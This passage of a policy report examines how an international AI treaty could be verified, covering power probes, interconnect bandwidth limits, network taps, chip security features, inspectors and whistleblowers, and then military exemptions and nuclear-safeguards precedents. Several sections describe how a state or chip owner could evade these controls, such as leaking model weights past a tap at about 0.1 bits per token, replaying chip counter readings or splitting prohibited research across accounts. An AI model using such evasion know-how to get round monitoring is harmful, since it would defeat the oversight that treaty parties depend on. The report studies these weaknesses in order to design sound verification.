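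A slow meter on a building's power supply reveals little beyond how busy the site is. A fast probe is riskier because researchers have used similar signals to recover the design and even the weights of neural networks. A treaty should let such a probe send its readings only to a sealed device that reports alarms.

### Limiting and tapping the network

Training across many chips depends on fast links, so inspectors could block it by restricting those links instead of trying to detect it. Scher and Thiergart give the example of groups of 128 chips, with fast links inside each group and only a slow connection to the outside. Inspectors would install the slow connection, seal it and check the cabling. The chips could still run a model for users, because questions and answers are short pieces of text that a slow connection can carry.

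If each of the 128 chips in a group produces 2,000 tokens (pieces of words) a second, the group sends out roughly a megabyte of plain text a second. Several groups training one model together have to exchange updates to its weights. For a model with 100 billion weights at two bytes each, an update is 200 gigabytes and would take more than two days to send at a megabyte a second.

Commercial services, however, typically wrap each token in about 200 bytes of formatting, according to Cankaya and colleagues. A connection fast enough to carry the formatted tokens would carry the same update in about an hour. That might be fast enough for training methods such as DiLoCo, which rarely exchange updates. A drafter should therefore require owners to add the formatting outside the restricted connection.

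The limit also does not prevent training inside a group. At 40% of top speed, 128 H100s would need about 226 days to reach the 10^24 FLOP at which the draft bans training, but only 23 days to reach its 10^23 FLOP cap on further training of existing models. Reinforcement learning is another problem, because most of the groups could generate attempts as text and send them to one group for training.

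Limiting interconnect bandwidth is still one of the most attractive methods for a treaty that mainly restricts large new models, because inspectors don't need to see any code or data. It is also among the methods closest to being ready for use. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* reports experiments on AI chips in which bandwidth limits separated training from inference. In 2026, the hardware company Amodo built a working prototype that limits the bandwidth of individual server trays.

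A network tap records traffic instead of limiting it. Cankaya and colleagues designed one for the point where a data centre connects to the outside world. The device overwrites the parts of each packet that could carry a hidden message, releases packets on a fixed schedule so that their timing can't carry one, and sends the inspectors a hash of the contents. An optical splitter gives the owner a copy of everything sent to the inspectors, so the owner can confirm that they receive only hashes. Inspectors can later ask for the original data behind any hash and have the trusted cluster check it.

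This tap makes it hard to get a secretly trained model out of the building, but it does not stop the training itself, so it is less useful if the owner is content to run the model there. Some data can also leak past the tap. If re-runs tolerate small differences in a model's answers, an owner can hide about 0.1 bits of data in each token. With a cluster of 200,000 chips at full capacity, the owner could then smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. Making inference exactly reproducible would prevent most of this leakage.

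Taps between the chips would observe training directly, but they would have to handle far more data. Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* lists unresolved questions, including whether a split optical signal needs amplifying and whether manufacturers can make enough fast hardware in time.

### Security features in chips and separate monitoring devices

A chip could also keep a signed log of its programs for confidential analysis. It would use secure boot, which allows only approved software to start, and confidential computing, which keeps programs and data encrypted while the chip works on them. This method could eventually give inspectors more precise evidence than any other while revealing very little confidential information.

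Relying on the chips' own reports would require China to trust Nvidia's hardware and the United States to trust Huawei's. Cankaya and colleagues cite a 2026 survey which found that no single technique gives enough assurance against hidden changes that a highly capable state makes during design or manufacture. Existing chips have counters for power, temperature and activity, and software can use them to recognise training with about 98% accuracy when nobody is cheating. But the chips' owner controls the software that reads the counters and could replay old readings.

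A separate device would avoid some of these problems. Under a proposal called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG), a secure processor would sit beside each AI chip and compare the contents of the chip's memory with the declared work. A sealed enclosure around both could destroy the chip if anyone tampered with it. The device could be added to existing chips, and both sides could examine its design, which would be much simpler than an AI chip's. But the device would have access to the owner's most valuable data, so a flaw in it would be serious for the owner as well as the inspectors.

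### Inspectors, interviews and whistleblowers

Resident inspectors can already check that nobody has moved chips, changed the cabling or interfered with a sensor. Scher and Thiergart argue that greater physical access can often replace missing technology. Scher and colleagues point to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which increasingly supplements inspections with round-the-clock surveillance. But inspectors cannot see what program is running by standing in a server hall, and if they read the code, they may remember it.

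Software may eventually protect secrets better than human inspectors do. According to an article on Lawfare, both sides can examine a program line by line to confirm that it keeps and transmits only what the job requires. The article describes a demonstration of mutually inspected code by the nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic. However, this is easier for a company cooperating with a friendly government than for two rival states.

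Interviews and whistleblower programmes can reveal any kind of violation, including ones that no sensor would detect. Their value depends mostly on how many people know about the violation. If 50 people know about a secret run and each independently has a 2% chance of reporting it, there is a 64% chance that somebody does. With ten people, the chance is 18%. A government would choose loyal staff for such a project and could threaten their families, so the real chances may be much lower. As AI systems take over more of the engineering, fewer people will need to know.

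A treaty also needs a way to start inspections. AMC Insights (2026), from Sweden's Alva Myrdal Centre, proposes a global monitoring network that uses data on power grids, chip exports and cloud services, backed by on-site inspections. An unexplained anomaly would trigger an inspection automatically. The centre argues that states tend not to request challenge inspections when a great power protects the suspect. That is a good reason to make the trigger automatic, although the rate of false alarms would have to be tolerable.

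### Six layers of verification

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, group these methods into six layers. They argue that each layer, if fully developed, could verify compliance on its own.

| Layer | What it could show | What it exposes | Readiness in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | What each chip ran | Little, unless a flaw leaks data | Basic versions on sale; not secure against states |
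| Network taps | Whether traffic matches declared work | Hashes to inspectors; samples to a trusted cluster | Designs and small-scale software |
| Analogue sensors, such as power meters | Whether physical signals fit the declared work | Little from slow meters; possibly model details from fast probes | Single-chip tests and simulations |
| Whistleblower programmes | Anything staff know about | What staff choose to report | Usable now |
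| Interviews | Inconsistencies between staff accounts | What staff let slip | Usable now |
| National intelligence | Secret orders, projects and sites | Whatever the agencies obtain | Already in use |

Several imperfect verification layers can be strong together if they fail for different reasons. If three layers each have a 70% chance of catching a violation and their failures are independent, the chance that at least one catches it is 1 - 0.3^3, or about 97%. If the same tricks defeat all three, the chance stays at 70%. Independence also helps when a state disputes an accusation, because an alarm from a power meter is more convincing when a whistleblower reports the same violation.

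Baker and colleagues describe the layers as "largely" independent, which seems slightly overstated. Network taps and analogue sensors both rely on a trusted cluster to check samples, so a compromised cluster would weaken both. Interviews and whistleblower programmes both depend on the loyalty of the same employees. A treaty drafter should probably count on three or four independent sources of evidence instead of six. Each layer also has to cover every way of cheating, because a state would choose the one least likely to be caught.

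The conclusions of Baker and colleagues apply to activities that use thousands of advanced chips for several months. Three thousand H100s running for 90 days would perform about 9 × 10^24 FLOP, nine times the limit at which the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues bans training. Verifying that treaty would therefore require more precise methods than the ones Baker and colleagues set out to assess.

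Harack and colleagues start from harsher assumptions in the Oxford report. They assume that developers can train large models across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency, and that better algorithms may quickly increase what a given amount of compute can do. They also assume that armed forces and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work, and that a treaty might have to regulate even that work in detail. They want their methods to work even if all four assumptions are correct.

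Despite this, the report is fairly optimistic. It finds that states could verify many agreements on AI without speculative advances in technology, and some with existing hardware. They could not verify rules on data-centre computing today, but probably could within a few years of serious effort. One scheme would need simple monitoring hardware in data centres and a mutually verified data centre that could check sensitive records privately. The report also finds that some rules would remain very difficult to verify, above all detailed rules for AI in mobile weapons, and that research and policy work now would make later agreements cheaper and less risky for the states that sign them.

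The main conclusion of both reports is that technology could make inspection and secrecy largely compatible but has not done so yet. But the reports share some authors, and both describe what engineers could build, which is weaker evidence than tests of actual equipment.

### How soon the methods could be ready

A 2024 estimate put secure on-chip mechanisms two to five years away, between 2026 and 2029. The early end of that range now looks too optimistic, since *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* still found no reliable mechanism in April 2026. Scher and Thiergart thought in November 2024 that engineers could design and test one kind of FlexHEG device in under two years and then fit it to existing chips, but they warned that most of the methods they reviewed needed years of research.

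In 2026, researchers moved several methods from theory to small experiments, testing current probes on real chips and bandwidth limits on real hardware. Network taps are less advanced. Cankaya and colleagues ran a software simulation of theirs at about 39 megabits a second, while a typical data-centre connection carries 100 gigabits a second. They expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months, so money should not be the main obstacle.

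A shortage of people may be limiting this work. Perrigo (2026), in *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race*, says "a small group of engineers" is doing it. *Fides*, an open-source test version of a network tap, cites Amodo's progress review of the 17 engineering projects that the AI Futures Project's plan needs. The review lists only four as active and most of the others as not started or not on track. This account is second-hand, but it fits the published experiments, none of which involves a whole data centre.

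A treaty signed today would therefore have to begin with cruder measures. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a survey by a self-described non-expert, concludes that a pause on training would probably mean shutting data centres down until verification tools allowed them to reopen. A shutdown would be enormously expensive, and few governments would agree to it. Resident inspectors and bandwidth limits might allow many sites to keep serving existing models in the meantime, but with more intrusion and a higher risk of undetected cheating. Re-running could follow once both sides had a cluster they trusted.

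### Why inference is harder to judge

Most of these methods work because training looks different from inference, but dangerous inference looks much like any other inference. A model designing a better training algorithm uses the same chips in much the same way as one helping a student with homework.

Checking what inference is used for requires looking at its content, which chip owners and their customers want to keep secret. The MIRI working paper proposes allowing only approved models and scaffolds (the software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks) and forbidding certain uses. A trusted cluster could confirm which model produced an answer by re-running the inference. It could also run another AI system that reads sampled conversations and reports only whether they break the rules.

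Random sampling works poorly when violations are rare. Suppose a site answers a billion requests a day and one in 100,000 contributes to prohibited research. A sample of 10,000 requests would contain, on average, 0.1 violations. If the screening system wrongly flags 1% of innocent requests, it would also produce about 100 false alarms. Checking every request would find most of the 10,000 violations, but they would be mixed in with ten million false alarms. Long research projects should be easier to recognise than single requests, but an owner could divide a project among many accounts.

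This matters more as models do more of the research. A data centre that never trains a large model could pass every test for hidden training and still help someone else build one, by running AI systems that improve algorithms.

Scher and Thiergart suggest keeping the weights of powerful models inside closely monitored data centres, so that inspectors know about every copy. They also suggest training models to refuse to help anyone violate an international agreement. They thought this was probably feasible for 2024 systems after a few years of research, but perhaps extremely difficult for much more capable ones. Neither measure helps with powerful models whose weights are already public.

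A cap on the total compute for AI research, discussed earlier, would be easier to check than the purpose of each request, but inspectors would still have to know which inference counts as research. The simplest rule they could enforce is a limit on how many chips may run the most capable models, though this would also restrict a great deal of harmless and profitable use.

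## Why armed forces and their suppliers would seek exemptions

Every method of checking chips requires owners to let inspectors install equipment or see records, and armed forces would probably be the least willing to do so. They are likely to ask for a military exemption, a rule that frees military facilities, users or purposes from some or all of a treaty's limits or inspections.

A military exemption could cover the treaty's limits or only its inspections. Exemption from the limits would let an army train models that the treaty forbids to everyone else. If it were exempt only from inspection, it would still have to obey the limits, but its rivals would have to trust that it did. Some of the arguments for an exemption concern only secrecy and so justify only freedom from inspection. Drafters who distinguish between the two exemptions can therefore concede less.

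### What armed forces already use

On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced that eight companies would put their AI on its classified networks. The Pentagon's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* lists SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. The agreements cover networks for secret data and the most highly classified systems. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) reports that some companies were still settling the details and that the Pentagon did not say when the models would be available.

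GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for unclassified work, attracted more than 1.3 million users in its first five months. They wrote tens of millions of prompts, or fewer than 80 each on average, so many people used it but fairly lightly. This use needed little hardware. If an answer takes 1,000 tokens and a chip produces 2,000 tokens a second, 100 million prompts would keep about four chips busy for five months. Agents working on long tasks need far more computing power, but even a hundredfold increase would require only about 400 chips. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes an official who says they get as much done in 20 minutes with Anthropic's Claude at home as in four hours on government systems.

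The US military increasingly relies on the Maven Smart System, which the data-analysis company Palantir runs. Project Maven began in 2017 to recognise targets in surveillance data. During the 2026 war with Iran, the system supplied real-time targeting and ranked targets by priority, according to Capital Brief, which cited the Washington Post's sources. In December, DefenseScoop reported on an internal memo outlining a new Autonomous Warfare Command, which would unite the Pentagon's drone efforts. The goal is for it to begin operating by 1 October 2027.

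China has similar ambitions. *Code, Command, and Conflict* (Mishra, Pandey and colleagues, 2025), a paper from a Harvard study group, describes a policy of military-civil fusion, which joins the civilian AI sector to the armed forces. Chinese law obliges companies to cooperate with state security bodies on request. In 2020 the leadership made "intelligentization", the military adoption of AI and other advanced technologies, part of its plan to modernise the People's Liberation Army (PLA) by 2035. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University have since used DeepSeek's model to generate military simulations.

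Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers linked to the PLA had built a military chatbot on Llama, Meta's open model. In 2025 Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology studied nearly 3,000 PLA contract notices related to AI and found many private companies and civilian universities among the winners. The notices are good evidence that the PLA buys from civilian suppliers, but much weaker evidence about what Chinese units use in operations, because Beijing publishes nothing comparable to the Pentagon's announcements.

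### Military advantage

The main advantage generals expect from AI is speed. Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, says that planning 1,000 strikes for a single day once took 50 people two weeks and now takes one person four hours (Stan, 2026, *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI*). At 40 working hours a week, that is a thousandfold saving in labour. Palantir sells the system, however, and the figure measures planning time, not whether the targets were right. The strike on a school in Minab, Iran, put the choice of targets in doubt. Ukraine used Palantir's software earlier to combine commercial satellite images with classified intelligence, and Mishra and colleagues credit it with helping Ukrainian forces hit Russian positions during the liberation of Kherson.

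These gains come from running models that already exist. The draft by Scher and colleagues would let owners keep running them in declared facilities, so a state could sign it and its army could keep using Maven. But the army would lose the better models that companies would otherwise have trained in the following years.

That loss would matter most in cyber conflict, where a slightly better model may find a flaw that the defender's model misses. The National Security Agency (NSA), America's signals intelligence agency, was reportedly using Anthropic's Mythos model in May 2026, before its public release and despite the government's ban on the company. An agency like that has an interest in frontier training. The need for the newest model is less clear in other areas. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general, said in February that large language models were "not ready for prime time in national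 security settings", according to PBS.

Military advantage also depends on what rivals have. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told reporters in September that relying on a single model had been a mistake, because its maker might have fallen behind the frontier. If a treaty held back every developer, an older model would be much less of a handicap. Armed forces would therefore need an exemption largely because a rival might have an exemption or be cheating.

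### Dependence on systems already in use

Armed forces could also argue that their operations depend on AI and that a treaty would disrupt them. The Pentagon's removal of Claude from its own systems in 2026 was a rough test of this argument.

On 27 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth set a six-month deadline for moving Anthropic's work to another provider. In mid-March the Pentagon's AI chief said it would take more than a month just to start replacing the Anthropic products in use in Iran, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). By 10 September, two weeks after the deadline, Michael said the transition was about 90% complete and that Maven had moved months earlier. A month later Sankar said the military had finished replacing Claude without affecting operations.

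Both men had reasons to make the change sound easy. A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that installing a different model is simple, but the magazine found that reworking everything built around the old one is harder. Still, the Pentagon changed a model in about seven months during a war.

The military replaced Claude with comparable models, so the episode doesn't show that it could manage without AI. It does suggest that a treaty could avoid suddenly cutting off armed forces' access to AI by letting them keep their current models and giving them time to move work between sites. Dependence on existing models justifies a transition period and continued inference, but it is a poor argument for training larger models, since nobody can depend on a system that doesn't exist yet.

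### The case that a state will not sign away its defence

The most serious argument for an exemption is that a rival might cheat. If advanced AI could decide a war, a state that stopped while its rival secretly continued might lose the ability to defend itself, and therefore to enforce the treaty. Inspectors cannot rule out such cheating, because a training run at the draft's limit needs only about 290 chips. A government might reasonably conclude that it needs a military project as insurance, and its generals could probably block any treaty that forbade one.

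The objection to a military exemption is that the rival would get it too. An American official who wants the Pentagon to stay free to train AI models has to accept the same freedom for China's People's Liberation Army, whose AI project is the threat the exemption was meant to guard against.

A calculation with illustrative numbers shows when a military project is worth having as insurance against a rival's. Suppose a state scores 0 if neither side has a project and −1 if only its rival does. If both do, it scores −0.4, because a military race risks losing control. If only the state itself has one, it scores −0.1, because that danger slightly outweighs the benefit of the lead. Staying out is then the better choice only if the state is at least 86% sure that its rival will stay out too. The threshold falls to 67% if inspections would expose the rival's project early enough to change the −1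 to −0.6.

With a written exemption, neither side can be confident that its rival won't run a project, because the rival can do so legally. Both sides then run one and end up at −0.4.

The result depends on leaders fearing their own project. If they value being the only side with advanced AI at +0.2 instead of −0.1, a project is the better choice whatever the rival does. A government that worries mainly about losing to its rival will want an exemption even with excellent inspection, while one that worries about losing control of its own systems may not. Evidence about how dangerous the systems are could therefore persuade more leaders than better sensors would.

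The side with more hardware might also prefer exemptions for both sides. The five American companies mentioned earlier owned about 14 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, compared with an estimated 1.5 to 2.8 million in China. Chinese negotiators would see an American exemption as permission for the stronger side to carry on.

### Would a slowdown let China win?

Supporters of exemptions often argue that any slowdown would benefit China. OpenAI makes a milder version of this argument for its own defence work in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), which states that the US military "absolutely needs strong AI models" because potential adversaries are adding AI to their systems.

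In *Fear of China's AI Is the New Missile Gap*, Vagle (2026) argues that the fear rests on a misreading of Beijing's capabilities. The missile gap was the American belief in the late 1950s that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. The Soviet Union had only a handful, and the United States was ahead.

The hardware figures support Vagle. Suppose the five American companies stopped at 14 million H100-equivalents and China had to rely on its own production, starting from Huawei's estimated maximum of 160,000 in 2025. If that output grew 2.6-fold each year, China would need about four more years to match the five companies' stock. Smuggling, legal imports or faster growth at Huawei would shorten that time.

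If American developers halted, China could match their models in six months to a year, by the estimates given earlier, but matching American hardware would take much longer. So the United States would probably lose its lead in models during a long halt of its own, though perhaps not in chips. This is a good argument against a long unilateral halt, but a treaty would hold back both countries. Someone who distrusts China's compliance should want intrusive inspection of the PLA and its suppliers, which China would hardly accept if the Pentagon were exempt.

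### Secrecy and the risk of a target list

Armed forces that own AI chips have better reasons to resist inspection than to resist limits. An intelligence agency's requests to a model reveal what the agency is looking for, and a weapons laboratory's programs may reveal how a warhead works. If inspectors checked declared work by re-running samples of it, the owners would have to send such records to a cluster that a rival's engineers had also examined, and no agency is likely to agree to that.

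Even a meter that shows only how busy a site is might reveal that planners are preparing an operation. Inspectors could reduce this risk by reading some meters weeks late, or by using sealed devices that report only alarms. Limits on the links between chips are better for military sites because they expose none of the work.

Secrecy can also hide a violation. A closed military site with 400 H100s, the generous estimate for GenAI.mil above, would reach the draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP in about 72 days. If no outsider may enter the site or take measurements there, compliance depends entirely on the owner's honesty.

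Armed forces would also worry about disclosing where their clusters are. Hendrycks and colleagues openly propose threatening data centres with sabotage and attack, so officers on both sides would see the treaty's register of clusters as a list of targets.

The register would reveal little about the largest sites that satellite images and public records do not already show. The risk is greater for small sites, concealed sites and details such as which cable or cooling plant a building cannot run without.

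An exemption could backfire if a state has to name the sites that inspectors may not enter, because naming them would show its rival which data centres matter most to its armed forces. The laws of war normally protect civilian buildings, but a data centre can lose that protection if it makes an effective contribution to military action. A cloud company with thousands of civilian customers in a building might therefore prefer ordinary inspection to having the building exempted as a military site.

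### Institutional and commercial interests

Officials and companies may want exemptions for reasons unrelated to national defence. A new command needs budgets and equipment, and its leaders will resist a treaty that caps either. Some company executives also hold military posts. Mishra and colleagues note that the US Army has appointed senior executives from Meta, OpenAI and Palantir to a unit called Detachment 201. The appointments don't show that anyone acted improperly, but they give the companies an easy way to argue their case inside the army.

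So far, military sales have been a small part of the leading AI developers' business. Anthropic's Pentagon contract was worth $200 million, less than 1% of the company's annualised revenue, which The Next Web's *Seven AI companies signed the Pentagon's terms* put at about $30 billion in May 2026. A treaty could change this. If only defence suppliers could legally train above the limit, a defence contract would be worth far more to a supplier than the Pentagon paid for it, because the supplier could keep improving its models while its competitors could not.

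Suppliers nonetheless disagree about military work, as Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows. Anthropic's July 2025 contract barred the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted to use the model for "all lawful purposes". When Anthropic refused, Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk and ordered contractors to stop doing any business with it, according to Bloomberg's *US Bars Anthropic Products From Agencies, Contractors* (2026).

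OpenAI signed an agreement at about the same time. Its contract allows all lawful purposes, but the company says the contract rules out mass domestic surveillance and directing autonomous weapons. OpenAI enforces these limits by running the models in the cloud, using its own safety software and involving cleared staff. It also told the government that Anthropic should not get the supply-chain label. The Next Web interprets the phrase "lawful operational use" in the later agreements as a deliberate replacement for the restrictions Anthropic had wanted.

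American courts have disagreed about the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that the Pentagon may stop buying Claude but may not punish Anthropic for refusing its terms (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*). On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the Pentagon's supply chain risk label on Anthropic, 2-1, under a separate supply-chain law. The majority said the president and the secretary must decide how to balance the competing risks (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*).

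The dispute is about how the military may use a finished model. The restrictions that Anthropic and OpenAI describe would not limit how large a model either company may train. A company can therefore refuse some military work and still want a military exemption, because the exemption would give it more freedom to train models.

The appeals court's reasoning also suggests that American judges would be slow to stop a president from claiming a broad exemption. If the exemption depended on having a defence contract, the Pentagon could decide which companies may train frontier models. A company labelled a supply-chain risk would then lose its permission to train them as well as the Pentagon's business.

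### Who counts as military-adjacent

Most military AI work takes place outside the armed forces, so an exemption for only the military's own computers would satisfy few of those asking for one. A military-adjacent actor is an organization outside the armed forces that does AI work for them or hosts it. The table starts with the armed forces and adds one type of organization at a time, using American examples.

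| Exempt group grows to include | Example | Computing capacity this could add |
|---|---|---|
| The armed forces' own machines | A navy data centre | Not public |
| Weapons laboratories | Lawrence Livermore | About 45,000 H100-equivalents in El Capitan alone |
| Intelligence agencies | NSA | Secret |
| Contractors | Palantir | Probably little of its own |
| Cloud providers with secret workloads | Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Oracle | Probably more than half the world's total, if whole companies count |
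| Frontier AI companies with defence contracts | OpenAI, SpaceX | Most leading American developers |
| Commercial data centres on bases | Fort Bliss | About 77,000 H100-equivalents per 100 megawatts |

Weapons laboratories have the clearest claim to secrecy, but they have enough computing power that exempting them would matter. One of their supercomputers, El Capitan, could complete the 10^26 FLOP run described at the start in a little over two months. Intelligence agencies are harder to classify. The NSA is part of the Pentagon, but OpenAI's agreement excludes it and the Pentagon's other intelligence agencies unless they sign a new agreement. A treaty that exempted "the armed forces" would need to specify whether the exemption covered these agencies.

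A contractor such as Palantir mostly supplies software and hosts other companies' models on secure networks, so an exemption for it would directly cover few chips. But its work runs on cloud providers' machines, so the exemption would soon have to cover those too.

The effect of exempting cloud providers depends on whether the treaty exempts a whole company or only a particular workload. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle are four of the five companies that own most of the world's AI computing capacity. If a classified contract exempted all of a company's data centres, the treaty would miss most of the chips it was meant to limit. If it exempted only the classified work, the exempt capacity could be quite small, because providers usually keep that work in separate buildings. Unclassified military work is harder to separate from civilian customers' work.

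Military exemptions are hardest to apply to frontier AI companies, which train a general model, adapt a version for the military and sell other versions to the public. Inspectors can in principle separate military from civilian inference, but they cannot divide the original training run the same way. If defence work qualifies the run for an exemption, the company can also sell the resulting model to hospitals and advertisers.

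Military-civil fusion makes the same problem worse in China. The laws that Mishra and colleagues describe can oblige any domestic company to help with state security, even one without a defence contract. If a legal duty to assist made a company military-adjacent, China could exempt its entire AI industry. If only published contracts counted, China could award contracts in secret and publish them when inspectors arrived. The United States could also stretch the definition of military-adjacent, because the Defense Production Act lets the president require companies to prioritise defence orders.

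### Commercial data centres on military bases

The hardest cases are data centres on military land that serve mostly civilian customers. In March 2026 the US Army chose the investment firm Carlyle to build a data centre at Fort Bliss in Texas, and the data-centre operator CyrusOne to build one at Dugway Proving Ground in Utah. Bloomberg's *Army Taps Private Capital to Build Data Centers on Its Bases* (2026) describes 50-year leases and billions of dollars of investment in each project, and links the programme to the armed forces' growing need for AI computing power.

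In November the Army offered land at nine more bases, including Fort Bragg and Fort Hood, on 25-year leases that it may extend. It prefers projects that combine a power plant with a commercial data centre, and will reject proposals for a data centre alone, according to *Map shows Army bases proposed for data center projects* (Cook, 2026). Developers have until 18 January 2027 to submit proposals.

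The U.S. Air Force describes the AI data centres proposed for its land as mainly commercial. Its *Have questions about the solicitation for AI data centers?* covers land at five bases, where private companies would finance, own and run the data centres. The Air Force does not require or guarantee any use of them for its own work, though one of its units could sign a separate contract as a customer. Where possible, it would move the base fence so that the data centre had its own entrance.

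The Air Force wants each project to reach at least 100 megawatts, enough to power about 77,000 H100-equivalents at 1.3 kilowatts each, the figure used earlier. Such a site could exceed the draft's training limit in nine hours. If developers built 100 megawatts at each of the sixteen Army and Air Force locations, the sites could power about 1.2 million H100-equivalents, not far below the low estimate for all AI chips in China at the end of 2025. Developers may never build at many of these locations, but treaty drafters have to plan for the possibility.

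An exemption for everything on a military base would cover privately owned data centres there, although most of their customers might be ordinary businesses. A developer could avoid inspectors by leasing land from the army, and redrawing a base's boundary could change a data centre's legal status. An exemption only for data centres the military owns would exclude these sites. But it would also exclude the classified work that Amazon or Microsoft does for the Pentagon, which the military would want to protect most.

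The Air Force also requires first refusal on electricity from any dedicated power plant during a grid failure, so the plant could have a military role even if every chip beside it served civilians. The base commander would then have a good reason to keep foreign inspectors away from the generators, but not from the servers. A separate entrance and power meter for the data centre would let inspectors check the servers without entering the rest of the base. Both are much cheaper to include before construction than to add afterwards, and most of these sites are still only proposed.

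## How earlier agreements treated military activity

Negotiators of earlier treaties faced similar demands from armed forces. Some treaties let states withdraw material from inspection for particular military uses. Others let inspectors into military sites but allowed the host state to conceal secret information, and several exempted all military activity. These treaties are the best guide to how an exemption for chips would work, although chips differ from uranium and nerve gas in important ways.

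### Nuclear fuel for submarines

The NPT, which opened for signature in 1968, imposes unequal duties. Five states had tested nuclear weapons before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. They may keep their weapons and promise only to negotiate towards disarmament. Every other party gives up nuclear weapons and accepts safeguards, which are the inspections and accounting that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to check that nobody diverts nuclear material to bombs.

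In 1967 Japan and the European Community members without nuclear weapons opposed a rule that applied safeguards only to states without such weapons, according to the US State Department's Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation. They feared it would put their nuclear industries at a commercial disadvantage. The United States responded by offering inspectors access to its civilian plants, but excluded sites of direct importance to national security. The agreement took effect in 1980, and the other four nuclear powers later made their own offers.

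This division has probably helped to keep the number of nuclear-armed states down to nine, but it is a poor model for a chip treaty. The NPT was meant to stop nuclear weapons spreading to more countries, so it could exempt those that already had them. A chip treaty has to slow the countries that lead in AI, and if it exempted the United States and China it would miss most frontier development. The commercial objection would probably return too, because cloud companies that had to admit inspectors would resent foreign competitors that didn't.

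Nuclear safeguards have a narrower and more instructive exemption, which in practice covers fuel for naval reactors, such as those in submarines. The IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972) is the template for safeguards agreements with non-nuclear states. Paragraph 14 lets a state take nuclear material out of safeguards for a military use that the NPT does not forbid. The VCDNP, a research centre in Vienna, explained in 2023 that the NPT bans nuclear explosives but not other military uses, so the committee that wrote the template had to provide for them. Italy and the Netherlands had shown interest in nuclear-powered ships.

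To use paragraph 14, a state tells the IAEA about the military activity. It confirms that the activity does not break an earlier promise to use the nuclear material peacefully, and that the material will not go into weapons while it is outside safeguards. The state and the IAEA then agree on when safeguards stop and what the state will report, including the total quantity and composition of the exempt material. Safeguards resume as soon as the material returns to peaceful use. The IAEA agrees only to the timing, procedure and reporting. It does not approve the military activity or receive classified information about it.

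For half a century no state used the clause. Canada announced plans for nuclear submarines in 1987 but dropped them two years later. In September 2021, Australia told the IAEA that it would acquire eight nuclear submarines under AUKUS, its pact with Britain and the United States. The submarines' reactors will arrive sealed, with enough weapon-grade uranium to last their lifetime.

Five years later, the two sides are still negotiating. In June, *Agenda item 11* (Australian Permanent Mission to the United Nations, Vienna, 2026) reported that they were discussing how to divide the new facilities into areas for nuclear accounting. By then, inspectors had visited relevant sites and taken environmental samples. In September, Britain promised on behalf of all three partners that the finished arrangement would go to the IAEA's Board "for appropriate action" (Foreign, Commonwealth & Development Office,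 *UK Right of Reply on behalf of AUKUS partners IAEA September 2026*, 2026). It is unclear from that phrase whether the Board would have to approve the arrangement.

China is the most persistent opponent of the AUKUS plan. In a paper it circulated through the IAEA in 2025, China objects that nuclear-weapon states have never transferred weapon-grade uranium to a non-nuclear state on a large scale outside safeguards. The AUKUS partners reply that the drafters of the NPT foresaw naval propulsion, and that the treaty permits transfers of uranium at any level of enrichment if it is not for weapons. The *EU Statement on Agenda Item 11* (2026) acknowledges Australia's promise not to enrich uranium or make nuclear fuel, but calls for full consideration of the proliferation risks.

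Brazil is building its own nuclear-powered submarine and will fuel it with low-enriched uranium, which is unsuitable for bombs. Brazil's safeguards agreement, which includes Argentina and a joint inspectorate, ABACC, provides for "special procedures" for naval fuel. Rauf (2026), in *Addressing the Challenges of Nuclear Submarine Proliferation to the IAEA's Comprehensive Safeguards*, writes that talks on these procedures have reportedly made more early progress than Australia's, though other IAEA members still have no clear picture of the procedures. Brazil has time to settle them. Petrov (2026) reports in *Brazil Nuclear Submarine Delayed to 2038 as Funding Falls Short* that the submarine is now due in 2038, 13 years late, and that the navy wants another $194 million a year.

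South Korea joined them in late 2025. The IAEA had found in 2004 that the country had failed to report experiments in uranium enrichment and plutonium separation. In November 2026 the agency expressed satisfaction in its first report on the submarine plan, according to the Korean news site Pressian, and Seoul expects to work out the details of verification with the agency.

Rauf calls paragraph 14 a loophole that will put several thousand kilograms of enriched uranium beyond the IAEA's accounting. Some of this will be Brazil's low-enriched fuel, but each tonne of weapon-grade uranium is enough for 40 bombs by the agency's measure of 25 kilograms per bomb. The immediate danger from Australia seems small, because its fuel will sit inside welded reactors that it has promised not to open. The precedent is more worrying, because a country that invokes the paragraph later could enrich its own uranium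 to weapon grade and call it submarine fuel.

Paragraph 14 has three features worth copying: the exemption applies to particular material in a particular activity, the state must report how much it has withdrawn, and safeguards resume afterwards. Leaving the terms for later negotiation worked less well. Australia and the IAEA have been negotiating for five years, and over a period that long the world's computing capacity would grow more than a hundredfold at the 2.6-fold annual growth given earlier.

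The idea of returning material to safeguards also transfers badly to chips. Inspectors can measure returned uranium and work out whether any is missing, but a chip that has spent a year training a prohibited model looks the same as before, and its owner still has the model.

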